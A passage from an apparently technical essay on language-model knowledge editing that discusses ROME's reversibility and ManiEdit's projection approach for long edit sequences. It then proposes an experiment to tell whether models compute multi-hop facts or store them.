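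Bancilhon and Spyratos asked for something stricter, that another ordinary update should be able to return the database to its earlier state. ROME doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one edit moves Ana to Sud Lab and a second moves her back to Norte Lab, with the same layer and the same key. Substituting the first edit into ROME's formula for the second gives

$$\hat W'=W+\frac{(v'_*-Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*},$$

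where $v'_*$ is the value that ROME finds for the second edit. The first edit has dropped out completely. But $\hat W'$ equals the original $W$ only if $v'_*=Wk_*$, the value Ana had at the start. ROME looks for a value that makes the model output "Norte Lab", and many values could do that. The answer returns to what it was, while Ana's other properties may not. An engineer who wants a true reversal has to save the original weights or the matrix that the edit added.

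Long sequences of edits raise the opposite problem, because later edits can accidentally undo earlier ones. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long passages of text instead of triples. Models edited with the earlier methods it tested all lost their general abilities within 100 to 200 edits. After 500 edits with ManiEdit, the model's performance stayed within 1% to 2% of the original's on most of six general tasks.

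ManiEdit protects earlier edits with a projection matrix, $P$, which satisfies $PK_i=0$ for the keys $K_i$ of every earlier edit. Multiplying each new update by $P$ leaves the earlier values unchanged. Each edit uses up some of the available directions, leaving fewer for new edits. The projection also makes earlier edits harder to reverse. In the exact version of the method, an update with the same keys as an earlier one becomes zero, so an engineer couldn't use those keys to correct a mistaken edit. To let later edits reverse earlier ones, the system would have to record which edits it may stop protecting.

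### An experiment to separate computed facts from stored ones

Shi's swaps are the closest test yet of whether models compute entailed facts, but they use questions that describe the bridge, and nobody controlled what the models had already read. A sharper test would train two small models from scratch on matching text about invented people and laboratories. Both would learn which laboratory each person works at and which city each laboratory is in. Only the second would also read sentences that state people's cities, such as "Ana works in Porto".

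The experimenter would then give Ana a new employer in both models, using a method like LEGIBLE, and check that each answers "Lyon" when asked for the city of Ana's employer. That answer would show that the new fact has reached the second hop. The result of the experiment would depend on how each model answers the shorter question, "Which city does Ana work in?"

| How the model gets Ana's city | City never stated in training | City stated in training |
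|---|---|---|
| Always computes it | Lyon | Lyon |
| Uses a stored answer if it has one | Lyon | Porto |
| Can't compute it from the short question | No reliable answer, even before the edit | Porto |

The text describing Hase and colleagues' artificial world stated people's occupations as well as their schools, so their experiment provides only part of this comparison. The edited model's failure to update occupations is consistent with the model having stored them separately. But without a matching model that had never read the occupations, we can't rule out that the new school never reached the second hop.
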